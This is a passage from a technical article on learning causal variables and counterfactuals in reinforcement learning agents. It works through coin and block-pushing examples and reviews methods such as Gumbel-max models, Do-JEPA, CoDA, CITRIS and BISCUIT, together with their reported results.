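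Timing causes another problem. In a counterfactual pair, the second picture shows everything that follows from the intervention. At 30 frames a second, a camera's frames are 33 milliseconds apart, and a collision can be over in much less. If the gripper hits the red block and the red block hits the blue one within that gap, both blocks have moved by the next frame, and the order of the frames doesn't show which moved first. If the effect is slow, the next frame doesn't show it, and by the time the blue block moves, the noise has changed and the agent has acted again. Brehmer and colleagues note that CITRIS, one of the methods that failed in the light tunnel, assumes that effects are slow enough for the recording to show them in order.

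The proof covers variables whose values lie on a line, such as the angle of a joint with a limited range. A joint that can turn all the way round has values on a circle, and Brehmer and colleagues show that the result can then fail. Suppose one dial turns a second dial, whose angle is the first angle plus noise, and each intervention spins a dial to a completely random angle. After an intervention on the second dial, the difference between the two angles is also completely random, whatever the first angle is. The first angle and the difference therefore look unrelated, and a model with no arrow between them produces exactly the same pairs.

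Finally, different states must give different pictures. This fails when the gripper hides the blue block or when two scenes differ only in how fast a block is moving.

### Why a perfect world model does not supply the missing picture

An agent could try to compute the missing half of a counterfactual pair by inferring the noise from what happened, changing the action and working out the new result. But this requires the structural equations. A world model gives only the probability of each next state, and even knowing these probabilities perfectly is not enough to compute the counterfactual.

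Suppose an agent chooses an action a, either 0 or 1, while the environment flips a fair coin u, also 0 or 1. The agent sees the next state but not the coin. In model A, the next state is u. In model B, it is u XOR a, which equals u if a = 0 and the opposite of u if a = 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next state is 1 after a = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the next state is 1 after a = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
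| Coin, if the agent chose a = 0 and saw 1 | u = 1 | u = 1 |
| What a = 1 would have produced on that toss | 1 | 0 |

The agent can try both actions a million times without learning which model is right, because both predict the same results for every experiment it can run. But they make opposite predictions about what would have happened on any particular toss had the agent chosen the other action. A single counterfactual pair would show which model is right, since its two outcomes are always equal in model A and always different in model B.

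The earlier calculation for the red block relied on the same kind of assumption. It used the equation "distance = 0.8 × push + noise" to work out that a 5 cm push would have moved the block 3 cm. Suppose the noise is symmetric around zero, and consider a second model that reverses the sign of the noise for pushes shorter than 7 cm. Both models give the same distribution of distances for every push, but under the second model the 5 cm push would have moved the block 4 + 1 = 5 cm.

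In both examples, the rival models give the same answer to every question about what happens if the agent takes an action, the kind of question Bareinboim and colleagues describe as typical of reinforcement learning. They differ only on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This difference disappears in a world without noise, because the state and the action then determine the outcome.

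### Narrowing the answers by assumption

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, looked for an assumption that would rule out implausible counterfactuals. In one example, an action leads to outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and another action changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The agent took the first action and saw outcome 2. One model that fits these probabilities implies that the other action would have produced outcome 3. This seems odd, because the other action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before.

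Their condition, counterfactual stability, excludes such answers. If outcome i happened, the other action could have led to a different outcome j only if changing the action multiplies the probability of j by more than it multiplies the probability of i. In the example, the factor is 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the other action would have led either to outcome 2 again or to outcome 4.

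The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition and gives an exact probability for each answer. It scores every outcome by adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the outcome's probability, and the outcome with the highest score happens. To simulate a different action, a program draws noise values consistent with what happened, replaces the probabilities with those for the new action, and finds which outcome now has the highest score. In the example, the model gives a 77% chance that outcome 2 would have happened anyway and a 23% chance that outcome 4 would have happened instead.

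In the coin example, the two actions have the same probabilities, so the highest score stays the same and the model gives the same answer as model A. That answer comes entirely from the assumption. Oberst and Sontag stress that no data can distinguish their mechanism from others that produce the same probabilities.

They used it mainly to find mistakes in a learned policy. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and hid the patients' blood sugar and diabetes from the learning program. Standard estimates rated the resulting policy above the original treatment, although it was worse. The counterfactual estimate was just as optimistic, but it also identified patients who had died and were predicted to survive under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The predicted recovery was wrong, but a doctor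 could use it to decide which record to check.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the range of answers across all structural models that fit the known probabilities. Suppose an observed outcome had probability p, and another outcome has probability q under a different action. Without further assumptions, the chance that the different action would have produced that other outcome lies between

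max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) and min(1, q/p).

For the coin, p = q = 0.5, so the range is 0 to 1 and the observation does not narrow it. If p = q = 0.9, the range is only 0.89 to 1. Counterfactuals are therefore nearly determined when the world has little noise, but become less constrained as the noise increases.

Lally and colleagues narrow the range by assuming counterfactual stability and monotonicity. Under monotonicity, seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the imagined case, and an outcome that could have happened but didn't can't become more likely. The Gumbel-max model can violate the second requirement. In their small example, it raises the probability of such an outcome from 0.6 to 0.65.

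They then computed policies that perform best under the least favourable model in the range, and compared them with policies based on the Gumbel-max model. The table shows the average width of the range over 20 observed trajectories in each environment, and the average worst-case reward over 100.

| Environment | Average width of range, no assumptions | Average width, both assumptions | Worst-case reward, robust policy | Worst-case reward, Gumbel-max policy |
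|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, less noise | 0.10 | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid world, more noise | 0.65 | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 0.36 | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.19 | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

The robust policies should do better in this comparison, because Lally and colleagues optimised them for the worst case. The size of the gap is more informative, particularly for sepsis, because it shows how much a policy can lose by relying on one untestable model. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes had the higher average reward, for example when the task was to improve on a sepsis trajectory that ended in catastrophe. The widths show that the two assumptions removed little of the ambiguity.

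Both approaches need a list of possible states, and the method by Lally and colleagues also assumes the transition probabilities between them are known. An agent with a camera has neither, and it would need to know the state variables to infer the noise and construct pairs, but the purpose of the pairs was to find those variables.

### When average effects are enough

An agent can often choose well without any of this. It needs to know which action gives the better result on average, and it can find out by trying both. In the coin example, both models correctly imply that the two actions are equally good. Chen, Wang and Li (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Quotient Models* that an agent needs only the differences between the expected consequences of its actions, so it can ignore anything that happens whichever action it takes, such as the lamp's flicker. Their training method uses runs that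 start from the same state with the same noise, but the differences it estimates are averages that ordinary experiments could also estimate.

Kim and colleagues prove a related result for agents that do use imagined alternatives. Their method makes an action more likely if its total reward was higher than that of imagined alternatives with the same luck. The resulting updates are correct on average if the imagined outcomes are exact for any structural model that fits the transition probabilities, even one that isn't the true model.

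In the coin example, let the reward equal the next state, and suppose the agent chose a = 0. Model A implies that the other action would have earned the same reward, so the difference between the two actions' rewards is always 0. Model B implies that the other action would have earned the opposite reward, so the difference is +1 on half of the tosses and −1 on the other half. Both models give the correct average difference of zero, but an agent using model B would need more tosses to estimate it accurately.

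Kim and colleagues also tested the idea on a browser game in which a dinosaur dodges random obstacles. They trained a world model on ordinary, unpaired play and used it to edit recorded moments, for example by replacing standing with jumping while keeping the same obstacles. Agents trained this way hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for agents that used the same kind of world model to imagine new futures. The second group's results varied widely between training runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

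This is a strong argument that good control doesn't require counterfactual pairs. It is also a reason to expect that reward alone won't lead an agent to the true causal model, because any model that fits the transition probabilities gives correct updates on average. Pairs still matter for explaining a particular episode and for proofs that use them to recover separate variables.

### What one-step prediction can replace

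Zhang and colleagues show how much an agent can learn from ordinary trajectories by using causal states, an idea from computational mechanics. Two histories of observations and actions belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Checking this directly would mean comparing many possible futures of each history, but an agent usually sees only one future for each.

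Their solution is to train a network with memory to predict the next observation and reward from the history and the current action. Longer predictions are chains of such steps. The probability of seeing o₁ and then o₂, if the agent takes action a₀ and then a₁, is

P(o₁ | history, a₀) × P(o₂ | history, a₀, o₁, a₁).

Each factor is a one-step prediction, and each step of a recorded trajectory is a training example for one such prediction. A network that predicts the next step correctly after every history and action also predicts every longer future correctly, even though its training data never contains two futures of the same history. The recorded actions must be varied enough for the network to learn all these predictions, and its memory must keep details that matter only later, such as the position of a block behind the gripper.

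What this secures is a predictive state, meaning a summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting what follows from each action. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best policy based on exact causal states is also the best policy based on the full history. For a learned approximation, they show that the loss in total reward is at most

2(e_r + γLe_d)/(1 − γ).

Here e_r and e_d are the largest errors in predicting the reward and the next state, L measures how sharply the best achievable reward changes between similar states, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards for each step of delay. If γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies the errors in the bracket by 200, so the guarantee weakens quickly as they grow. If those errors add up to 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 units of total discounted reward.

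Despite their name, causal states do not separate the causal variables. If each block can be in ten places and nothing else on the table varies, there are 100 causal states, and a network can number them in any order. It predicts equally well whether or not the numbering indicates that state 37 means R = 3 and B = 7. If positions are continuous, the rotated coordinates P and Q predict the next frame as well as R and B do, because each pair can be computed from the other.

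Zhang and colleagues connect causal states to causal variables, but only by assuming that the state already consists of separate variables and that each action intervenes on some of them. They then prove that an encoding is a valid predictive state if it keeps the variables that affect the reward and future observations, together with the causes of those variables. The theorem derives a predictive state from separate variables, whereas an agent with a camera would have to derive the separate variables from a predictive state. A network that stores P and Q already predicts perfectly, so training it to predict better would not make it switch to R and B.

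## Making counterfactual pairs with simulators and recombined data

A recording of a push shows only one outcome, but a counterfactual pair needs two outcomes from the same moment. The second outcome is easy to get in a simulator, because a program can save the simulator's full state, including its random-number generator, and rerun it from there with a different action. Without a simulator, researchers have tried to assemble the second outcome from other recordings or compute it with a learned model.

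### One saved state, two actions

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, train world models on pairs from a simulator. Their models are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict an encoding of the next picture instead of its pixels. The simulator runs each saved state once with an action a and once with a reference action, which usually means doing nothing. The noise and any later actions are the same in both runs. An encoder turns the resulting pictures into lists of numbers, z(a) and z(reference), and the paired effect is their difference:

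Δz = z(a) − z(reference)

If the lamp over the table flickers, it flickers identically in both runs. Subtracting one run's encoding from the other's removes the flicker's contribution completely if the flicker only adds something to the encoding, but not if it also changes how the encoder represents the blocks.

Saving a simulator's full state requires care. In an early version of a block-pushing task, Resani and Shi restored the objects' positions but not the physics engine's stored contact information, and repeated runs of the same actions ended up 1.6 units apart. The corrected version repeats a run exactly.

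Training combines ordinary next-step prediction with extra losses, each of which penalises one kind of mistake:

- The effect loss is the squared difference between the true Δz and the predicted one. The model makes its prediction by running twice from the same history, once with each action.
- The support loss concerns where the action enters. Its target is each object's share of the squared change in the first step. If the gripper's coordinates change by 3 and the red block's by 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1.
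- The propagation loss concerns where the effect goes next. If the red block first differs between the two runs at step 2 and the blue block at step 3, training strengthens a link from red to blue.
- The invariance losses push the predicted effect towards zero for objects that never responded. They also penalise a model whose predicted effect changes when only the scene's appearance does.

All these targets are computed from the simulated runs, without the simulator's causal graph. But the support and propagation losses work only if the encoding already has a separate slot for each object. The effect loss doesn't need these slots, so it is the one that Resani and Shi tested most fully on images.

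Each pair contains two runs, so a model trained on pairs might do better just because it has seen more data. Resani and Shi therefore trained a control model on the same runs, treating each as a separate example.

### Finding where an action enters

To test the support loss, Resani and Shi simulated four objects in a ring, each of which affects the next, and three nuisance variables that the action cannot affect. The action is an impulse at a point near its target, so the model has to work out which object it hits. In the training data, a hidden factor gave the nuisance variables a correlation of 0.95 with the action. They reversed this correlation in the test data.

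An action directly affects very few variables, so a model can be restricted to sending the action into a single slot to help it find the right one. With only this restriction, the model chose a nuisance variable in every test case. Adding the effect loss did not help, because the model could send the action into any slot and then pass the effect on to the right object. With both the effect loss and the support loss, the model found the right object in 99.95% of cases. Resani and Shi also changed a setting that sharpens the choice of slot but did not test that change separately, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

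The model with the lowest prediction error in this comparison had no mechanism for locating the action. Accurate prediction therefore did not show that a model had located the action correctly, just as it does not show that a network has stored R and B instead of P and Q.

The propagation loss recovered all four links of the ring, and no others, in each of three training runs. This success depends on how often the camera takes a picture. In a second simulation with six objects, Resani and Shi gradually increased the number of causal steps hidden between consecutive frames. The table gives F1 scores, which equal 1 if a model finds every link without adding a false one.

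| Causal steps between frames | F1 for direct links | F1 for which objects an effect can reach | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.0105 |
| 2 | 0.549 | 0.935 | 0.0103 |
| 3 | 0.502 | 0.992 | 0.0105 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.894 | 0.0104 |

When frames are two steps apart, a chain of collisions produces the same data as a gripper that hits both blocks. Even exact counterfactual pairs then show only which objects an effect can reach. The prediction error barely changes, so again it does not reveal the problem.

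### Results from pictures

Push-T is a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Resani and Shi took LeWM, a published world model for this task, and trained it further on 10,000 counterfactual pairs. The action moved the block in half of them. The retrained model's error in predicting an action's effect was 28.4% lower than the control model's, and its error in predicting what actually followed an action (the factual error) also fell.

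These errors are distances between encodings, and the improvement was less consistent when measured as movement of the block. In a new set of 5,000 pairs using randomly sampled expert actions, only 6.5% of the actions moved the block. The effect error in the encoding was 11.2% lower than the control's, mostly because the model got better at predicting that nothing would happen. When the block moved, the error in its predicted displacement was about 3% higher than the control's. Training on natural sequences of expert actions instead lowered the displacement error by 13.5% on new sequences of the same kind. The benefit therefore depended on training with the kinds of action that appeared in the test.

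In one task from CausalWorld, a simulated robot benchmark, a finger pushes a block. Resani and Shi discarded their first dataset for this task because a classifier could partly predict from the starting positions and the action whether the block would respond. After they balanced the data, the classifier did no better than guessing. They then trained models from scratch on three newly generated datasets. When they changed the block's mass and the friction, the effect error on pairs where the block responded was about 20% lower than the control's. But the factual error was 51 to 53% higher. When they instead started from a trained control model and added the effect loss only at the end, the factual error was no longer higher, and the effect error under changed physics was still about 13% lower.

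Better predictions of effects did not improve planning. The original LeWM model solved 94% of 50 Push-T episodes. Further training on pairs cut this to 54%, and the control, trained without the effect loss, fell to 58%, so the damage came mainly from retraining on these data. Resani and Shi then froze the original model and trained a small addition that corrects only the difference between an action and doing nothing. Over 600 episodes, this version succeeded 87.7% of the time and the original 87.8%.

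### Hiding an object instead of changing the world

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses "intervention" to mean an operation that happens only inside the model. An encoder first divides each video frame into slots, roughly one per object. During training, the program hides some objects' slots in all but the earliest frame, and the predictor has to fill them in from the other objects. For example, if a red block is hidden, the predictor can use a blue block's motion after the two collide to help infer the red block's path. This discourages the predictor from just extending each object's own past motion.

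Hiding an object does not change the recorded video, however. Suppose someone always dims the lamp before the gripper pushes the red block. When the block is hidden, the lamp helps to predict the block's position, so the best predictor will use the lamp. In a simulated pair, the lamp is the same in both runs, so it cannot account for any difference between them. Nam and colleagues describe the objects that the predictor relies on as useful for prediction, not as true causes, and do not claim causal identifiability.

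The method still improved performance. On CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects, accuracy on counterfactual questions rose from 47.7% with no slots hidden to 68.8% with four of the seven hidden. The best number of slots to hide depended on the encoder. With a different encoder, hiding two slots raised accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%. In Push-T, planning success rose from 76.0% to 88.7%. A model that used small image patches instead of objects reached 91.3%, but took more than eight times as long to plan.

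Hiding objects therefore improved planning, while training on true pairs did not. However, the two studies started from different models, and LeWM had less room to improve. Resani and Shi compared the approaches more directly by applying their own version of the hiding method to the same object slots in Push-T. The errors below are in pixels.

| Training | Factual error | Effect error when the block moved |
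|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects | 39.0 | 20.3 |
| Control: both runs and altered backgrounds, never compared | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Do-JEPA: the same data, with comparisons | 27.2 | 17.9 |

Do-JEPA beat the hiding method, but the control beat Do-JEPA on both measures. Do-JEPA was slightly better than the control at detecting whether the block would move. Changing the background also altered Do-JEPA's predicted effects 20% less than the control's when measured in the encoding, but slightly more when measured in pixels. In a breakdown from a single training run, most of the improvement came from copies of the scenes with a different background pattern. This suggests that a simulator helps here more by producing varied data than by matching runs exactly.

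### How much shared noise helps

The case for exact matching is strongest when the world varies a lot in ways the agent cannot influence. Chen and colleagues designed the Counterfactual Quotient Model for agents that need only the differences between their actions' outcomes, and it predicts only those differences. From one state, a simulator runs every candidate action with the same noise and the same later actions. The training target for each action is its outcome minus the average outcome across actions. "Quotient" is a mathematical term for treating things as equal if they differ only in a specified way. Here, two predictions count as equal if they differ by the same amount for every action.

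To see what the shared noise achieves, write the outcome of action a as C + E_a, where C is everything the action does not influence, such as the drift of the lamp. Suppose that C has a variance of 36 and that the difference E_a − E_b between two actions has a variance of 1. With shared noise,

(C + E_a) − (C + E_b) = E_a − E_b,

so the variance of the measured difference is 1. If the two runs have separate, independent noise, C no longer cancels, and the variance is 36 + 36 + 1 = 73. Estimating the average difference with a standard error of 0.1 then takes 7,300 pairs of runs instead of 100. Both methods converge on the same average.

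Chen and colleagues tested the model on four simulated bodies. They added 64 numbers that drift regardless of the action to each body's measurements, then mixed everything so that the model could not ignore any single input. The model had to choose the best first action for a new reward, counted over the next 12 steps. The table shows how often it chose correctly.

| Simulated body | Guessing | Quotient model | World model of the same size | Network trained on rewards |
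|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 33% | 99.98% | 25.2% | 99.0% |
| Reacher | 20% | 95.5% | 26.0% | 85.3% |
| Cheetah | 20% | 64.1% | 26.9% | 61.2% |
| Walker | 20% | 31.3% | 29.9% | 26.7% |

The large gap on Reacher, a simulated arm, is partly due to the design of the test. Both the quotient model and the world model had to make their predictions from only eight numbers, and the world model had to use them to represent the strong drift as well as the arm. The network trained directly on rewards came closer to the quotient model on most of the bodies. Every method failed on Walker, which has legs and frequent contact with the ground. The quotient model predicted effects there less accurately than if it had always predicted no effect. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the eight-number limit, since the directions in which actions change the outcome can differ from state to state.

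These scores measure single choices from a list of three or five actions. Chen and colleagues did not measure the reward an agent would earn by using the model throughout a task, and they used numerical measurements rather than images.

### Exact pairs can still leave the blocks mixed

Running a simulator twice from the same saved state satisfies the same-noise condition in the proof by Brehmer and colleagues. It does not satisfy the proof's conditions about interventions, because the agent still acts through the gripper and a push is not a perfect intervention.

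In the earlier example with a 10 cm and a 5 cm push, the longer push moved both blocks 4 cm further. In the rotated coordinates P = (R − B)/√2 and Q = (R + B)/√2, the same effect changes P by 0 and Q by 5.66. The squared size of the effect is 32 in both coordinate systems (4² + 4² and 0² + 5.66²), so a loss based on squared differences cannot favour R and B over P and Q. Penalising the number of coordinates that change would even select the wrong description for this pair, since only Q changes.

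A simulator could also move the blue block to a random place, which would be a perfect intervention, but it must already have a variable for the block's position. Such pairs can teach an encoder to read known variables from pictures, as in the experiments by Brehmer and colleagues, but someone has already chosen those variables. Resani and Shi say that they do not recover causal variables or graphs from pixels, and Chen and colleagues do not claim to learn the causal graph.

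### Recombining recorded transitions

When objects do not touch, recorded data about them can be recombined without a simulator. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduced CoDA, a method that does this by swapping parts of recorded transitions. A transition is one step of a trajectory, consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

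Suppose in one recording the gripper pushes the red block from 2 cm to 5 cm while the blue block rests at 30 cm. In another, the gripper and the red block are still while the blue block slides from 40 cm to 38 cm. Nothing touches the blue block in either recording, so CoDA can combine them into a new transition in which the red block moves from 2 cm to 5 cm and the blue block from 40 cm to 38 cm. Both motions were recorded, noise included, so CoDA does not have to predict them. It then checks that the blue block would not interact with the gripper or the red block in the new scene either. If the blue block had been sliding near the 4 cm mark, the red block would have hit it, and CoDA would discard the combination.

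If n recordings each contain m parts that do not interact, their parts can be combined in n^m ways. For example, a thousand recordings with two such parts yield a million transitions.

The method requires knowing which parts of the state interact at each step. Pitis and colleagues trained a network to predict the next state and checked which parts of the current state it used for each prediction. For one set of robot tasks, they instead assumed that objects more than 10 cm apart do not interact. In a simulated game of Pong with 50,000 recorded transitions, an agent trained on the real data alone succeeded 22.8% of the time. Adding an equal amount of data from a learned world model raised this to 36.6%, while adding the same amount of recombined data raised it to 66.6%. With 250,000 transitions, the gain from recombined data was smaller, with success rising from 78.2% to 85.0%. They estimate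 that recombination helped about as much as doubling the real data.

An original transition and its recombined version can form a counterfactual pair, because the red block moves the same way, with the same noise, while the blue block's position differs. However, making this pair with CoDA requires knowing which numbers describe the blue block. Pitis and colleagues assume the division of the state into objects is known, and leave learning from pixels to future work. CoDA also cannot show how a harder push would have changed a particular collision. It can only move a whole collision into a new scene, so it adds no new information about the interactions themselves.

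*Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also swaps variables, but to help the agent concentrate on what matters for its task. It first estimates which state variables affect the reward using DirectLiNGAM, a program that finds causal graphs under the assumption that relations are linear. It then swaps the variables that seem to have no effect on the reward.

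This rule does not check whether the objects interacted. Suppose the reward depends only on the blue block's position. The red block has no direct effect on the reward, so the method could replace it with a red block from another recording, even at the moment of a collision. The new transition would show the blue block moving with nothing touching it. Such data may still be useful for learning a policy, but it would mislead a method trying to learn the causal graph.

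When Cao and colleagues left out the swapped data on eight simulated movement tasks, the average reward fell on all eight. The drop was less than 1% on four tasks, 3 to 6% on three, and 19% on one, where results varied widely between training runs. They also tried the method on image-based tasks by adding it to an existing method for learning hidden variables. They have not yet applied it to real robots.

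### Generating alternatives with a learned model

A learned causal model could generate alternatives even for collisions. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, explains how, using the three-step calculation for counterfactuals. A causal model infers the noise from the recording, whereas an ordinary world model draws new noise from a fixed distribution. For the imagined 5 cm push in the earlier example, the causal model would predict 3 cm, and the ordinary model would predict 4 cm on average.

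Buesing and others (2019) used a causal model to generate whole alternative trajectories. According to Pitis and colleagues, this reduced the variance of the estimates used to improve the policy. Lu and others (2020) used a structural causal model to let an agent learn from fewer interactions with its environment. Both uses are sensible because an agent can benefit from imagined outcomes that are correct only on average.

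However, using a learned model to generate counterfactual pairs for finding the variables is circular. To infer the noise and change one variable, the model must already have variables and equations. The recordings don't determine either of them, so both depend partly on the model's assumptions, which then appear in the generated pairs as if they were evidence.

Suppose a network has learned P and Q instead of the true variables, R and B. To simulate an intervention on one variable, it changes P, leaves Q fixed and generates a new image. Repeating this for both variables produces a large set of pairs in which exactly one of P and Q changes. These pairs meet the conditions of the identifiability proof, but with P and Q in place of the true variables. A second network trained on them would recover P and Q almost perfectly, which would appear to confirm that the first network had learned the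 right variables.

The same happens with the equations. In the earlier coin example, pairs always agree with the model that generated them, whether A or B, although no experiment can distinguish the two models.

Learned models also make ordinary prediction errors. In one experiment, Pitis and colleagues used the same network both to decide which parts of a scene interacted and to generate new transitions directly. The first use helped the agent, but the second worked poorly. Apparently, a network can recognise that two objects are not interacting even when it cannot predict exactly how they move.

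### Approximate pairs in the real world

A robot can return blocks to their starting places and try a different push, but it cannot exactly reproduce the friction, the lamp's flicker or every object's position. Resani and Shi warn that differences between real trials are therefore noisy and may be biased, and they leave learning from approximate real pairs to future work.

With the earlier variances, even a small imperfection in the reset removes much of the benefit. Suppose a careful reset reproduces 90% of the variance that a simulator would share between two runs. Then 3.6 of the original 36 units vary independently in each run, and the variance of the measured difference is 3.6 + 3.6 + 1 = 8.2, which is far better than 73 but much worse than 1. More trials can average out the noise, but not a systematic difference. If the robot always tries the harder push second, when its motor is warmer,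 the comparison includes the effect of the warm motor. Randomizing the order would prevent this.

The proof for counterfactual pairs relies on sorting individual pairs by which variable was changed. After an imperfect reset, every variable differs slightly in every pair, so the proof no longer applies, even with averaging. This problem is worse in the real kitchen pictures that Liu and colleagues collected.

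Some methods don't need the two runs in a pair to match as closely. In *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning*, He, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) trained a network on two successive simulated runs in CausalWorld. The network receives the first run and the start of a second, which has a different goal, and predicts the rest of the second. Both runs use the same block, with the same mass, but their noise can differ, so a robot in a laboratory could in principle collect such data. An agent that received the network's summary of the runs did at least as well as the comparison agents in 10 of 12 test conditions. But He and colleagues gave the network the simulator's own variables instead of pictures, so it did not have to discover them, and they left tests on a physical robot for later.

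Chen and colleagues also derive a way to estimate the effects of actions from ordinary trajectories, though they have not tested it. A classifier estimates which action the agent took in a given state from what happened afterward. Suppose the agent pushes left half of the time, but left pushes account for 90% of the cases in which the blue block later reaches its mark. That outcome is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as common after a left push as on average. The calculation needs no reset or shared noise, but the agent must have tried every action often enough in similar states. It also estimates only average effects, so it could not distinguish the two coin models.

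## Using time and actions in place of counterfactual pairs

Ordinary trajectories cannot distinguish the two coin models, but an agent can learn what its variables are without knowing which model is correct. The probabilities of what follows each action may be enough, provided that actions affect different variables in different ways. Methods that use these probabilities compare distributions of transitions instead of individual pairs of frames, so no two frames have to share their noise.

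### How an action exposes a mixture

The idea comes from nonlinear independent component analysis, where some proofs use an extra observed quantity, called an auxiliary variable, that shifts the distributions of the hidden variables. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick, 2026) lists time, experimental conditions, interventions and control inputs as examples. An agent records at least two of these, the time and its own actions.

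Suppose the gripper pushes the red block either gently or hard, always from the same starting state. After a gentle push, the blocks' next positions, R and B, are independent Gaussians with variance 1. A hard push raises the variance of R to 4 but doesn't affect the blue block. The table shows how each push affects the true coordinates and the rotated ones, P = (R − B)/√2 and Q = (R + B)/√2.

| | Gentle push | Hard push |
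|---|---|---|
| Variance of R | 1 | 4 |
| Variance of B | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between R and B | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of P, and of Q | 1 | 2.5 |
| Correlation between P and Q | 0 | 0.6 |

A learning program can require its coordinates to be independent of each other once the previous state and the action are known. Both descriptions meet this requirement if the data contain only gentle pushes, but P and Q fail it when the data include hard pushes.

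The test works only if the hard push affects the two blocks' variances differently. If it raised both variances to 4, P and Q would be independent again. The test also fails if the hard push moves the red block 2 units further on average but leaves its variance at 1, because P and Q then both shift by 1.41 and remain independent. The push still changes both P and Q but only one of R and B. A program can use that difference only if it assumes something about how actions affect variables. Researchers have tried several such assumptions.

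Sandilya and colleagues applied the auxiliary-variable approach to a pretrained diffusion model, which generates video by gradually removing noise. They left the model unchanged and trained a small network to convert the model's internal encoding into new coordinates. On simulated physical systems and robots, the small network recovered groups of variables almost perfectly, and for a falling body it also recovered the exact causal graph. Sandilya and colleagues warn that the coordinates may still mix variables within a group if the theorem's assumptions hold only approximately.

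### CITRIS and known intervention targets

*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) gives the learning program the most help. Each frame comes with a flag for each causal variable that records whether an intervention changed it. The program does not receive the variables' values, and the interventions need not be perfect.

The network encodes a picture as a list of numbers and assigns each number either to one causal variable or to a leftover group. It predicts each variable's next numbers from the previous encoding and that variable's own flag. A coordinate such as P responds to interventions on either block, but the network can use only one of the two flags to predict it. The network therefore predicts P less accurately than it would predict R or B, so training favours the true variables.

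Lippe and colleagues tested this on rendered sequences with seven causal variables, including an object's position, rotation and shape. They report two average R² scores. The first is between each variable and the coordinates assigned to it, and is ideally 1. The second is the highest R² between those coordinates and any other variable, and is ideally 0. CITRIS scored 0.98 and 0.04, while a comparison model with the same flags but a less restricted structure scored 0.80 and 0.29. The test images used independently chosen values for the variables, so correlations between them did not inflate the scores. When training left out two of the seven shapes, CITRIS still scored 0.94 and 0.15 on those shapes.

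These results are much better than the average R² of 0.09 that Gamella and colleagues measured for CITRIS in the light tunnel. The theorem is the same in both cases, so success on rendered scenes is little evidence of how well the method works with a real camera.

The flags also cannot separate some variables. Lippe and colleagues prove that if interventions always change two variables together, or never change either, then in some systems no method can use such data to tell them apart. An intervention may also affect only part of a variable. Suppose a ball sits in one of two boxes, and each intervention moves it to the same place in the other box. CITRIS can learn which box the ball is in, but assigns its position within the box to the leftover group.

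A robot has a record of the commands it sent to its motors, but not of which variables each command changed. Whether the gripper touched the red block, for example, depends on the block's position, which is one of the variables the robot still has to learn. A simulator can flag which variables changed because it already contains them.

### BISCUIT and unknown on-off interactions

*BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) replaces the flags with the assumption that each variable has only two mechanisms, one for when the agent leaves it alone and one for when the agent interacts with it. An unknown switch, which depends on the action and the previous state, selects between them. The program has to learn both the variables and their switches from the images and actions.

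The assumption uses the information that the independence test did not use. Suppose touching either block shifts its average position by 2 and leaves its variance unchanged.

| What the agent touches | Average R | Average B | Average P | Average Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red block | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Blue block | 0 | 2 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| Both blocks | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.83 |

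R and B have two possible averages each, which one switch can describe. P and Q have three each, so they violate the assumption.

The theorem requires every variable to have a distinct interaction pattern. No variable's switch may be always on, always off, or predictable from another variable's switch. If the switches depend only on the action, ⌊log₂K⌋ + 2 different actions (with log₂K rounded down) can be enough for K variables. Four actions allow 16 patterns of on and off. Two of these are constant, and the other 14 form seven pairs of opposites. Only one pattern from each pair is usable, because each predicts the other, so four actions can separate up to seven variables.

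The interactions must also vary enough in their effects. This holds if an interaction changes the shape of a variable's distribution, for instance its variance. It also holds if an interaction's effect depends on the previous state differently for each variable, as when the outcome of a collision depends on each object's own speed. This second condition covers Gaussian noise with constant variance, which many earlier theorems exclude.

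Lippe and colleagues first tested BISCUIT on pictures of coloured tiles that change when a robot arm touches them. It accurately recovered systems of six and nine variables, even with the minimum number of actions (four and five, respectively). They then tested it on two more realistic simulations, using the same two R² averages as measures that were used for CITRIS.

| Simulation | BISCUIT: match, leakage | Best match among three earlier methods |
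|---|---|---|
| CausalWorld, a three-fingered robot | 0.97, 0.01 | 0.32 |
| iTHOR, a kitchen with 18 variables | 0.96, 0.15 | 0.63 |

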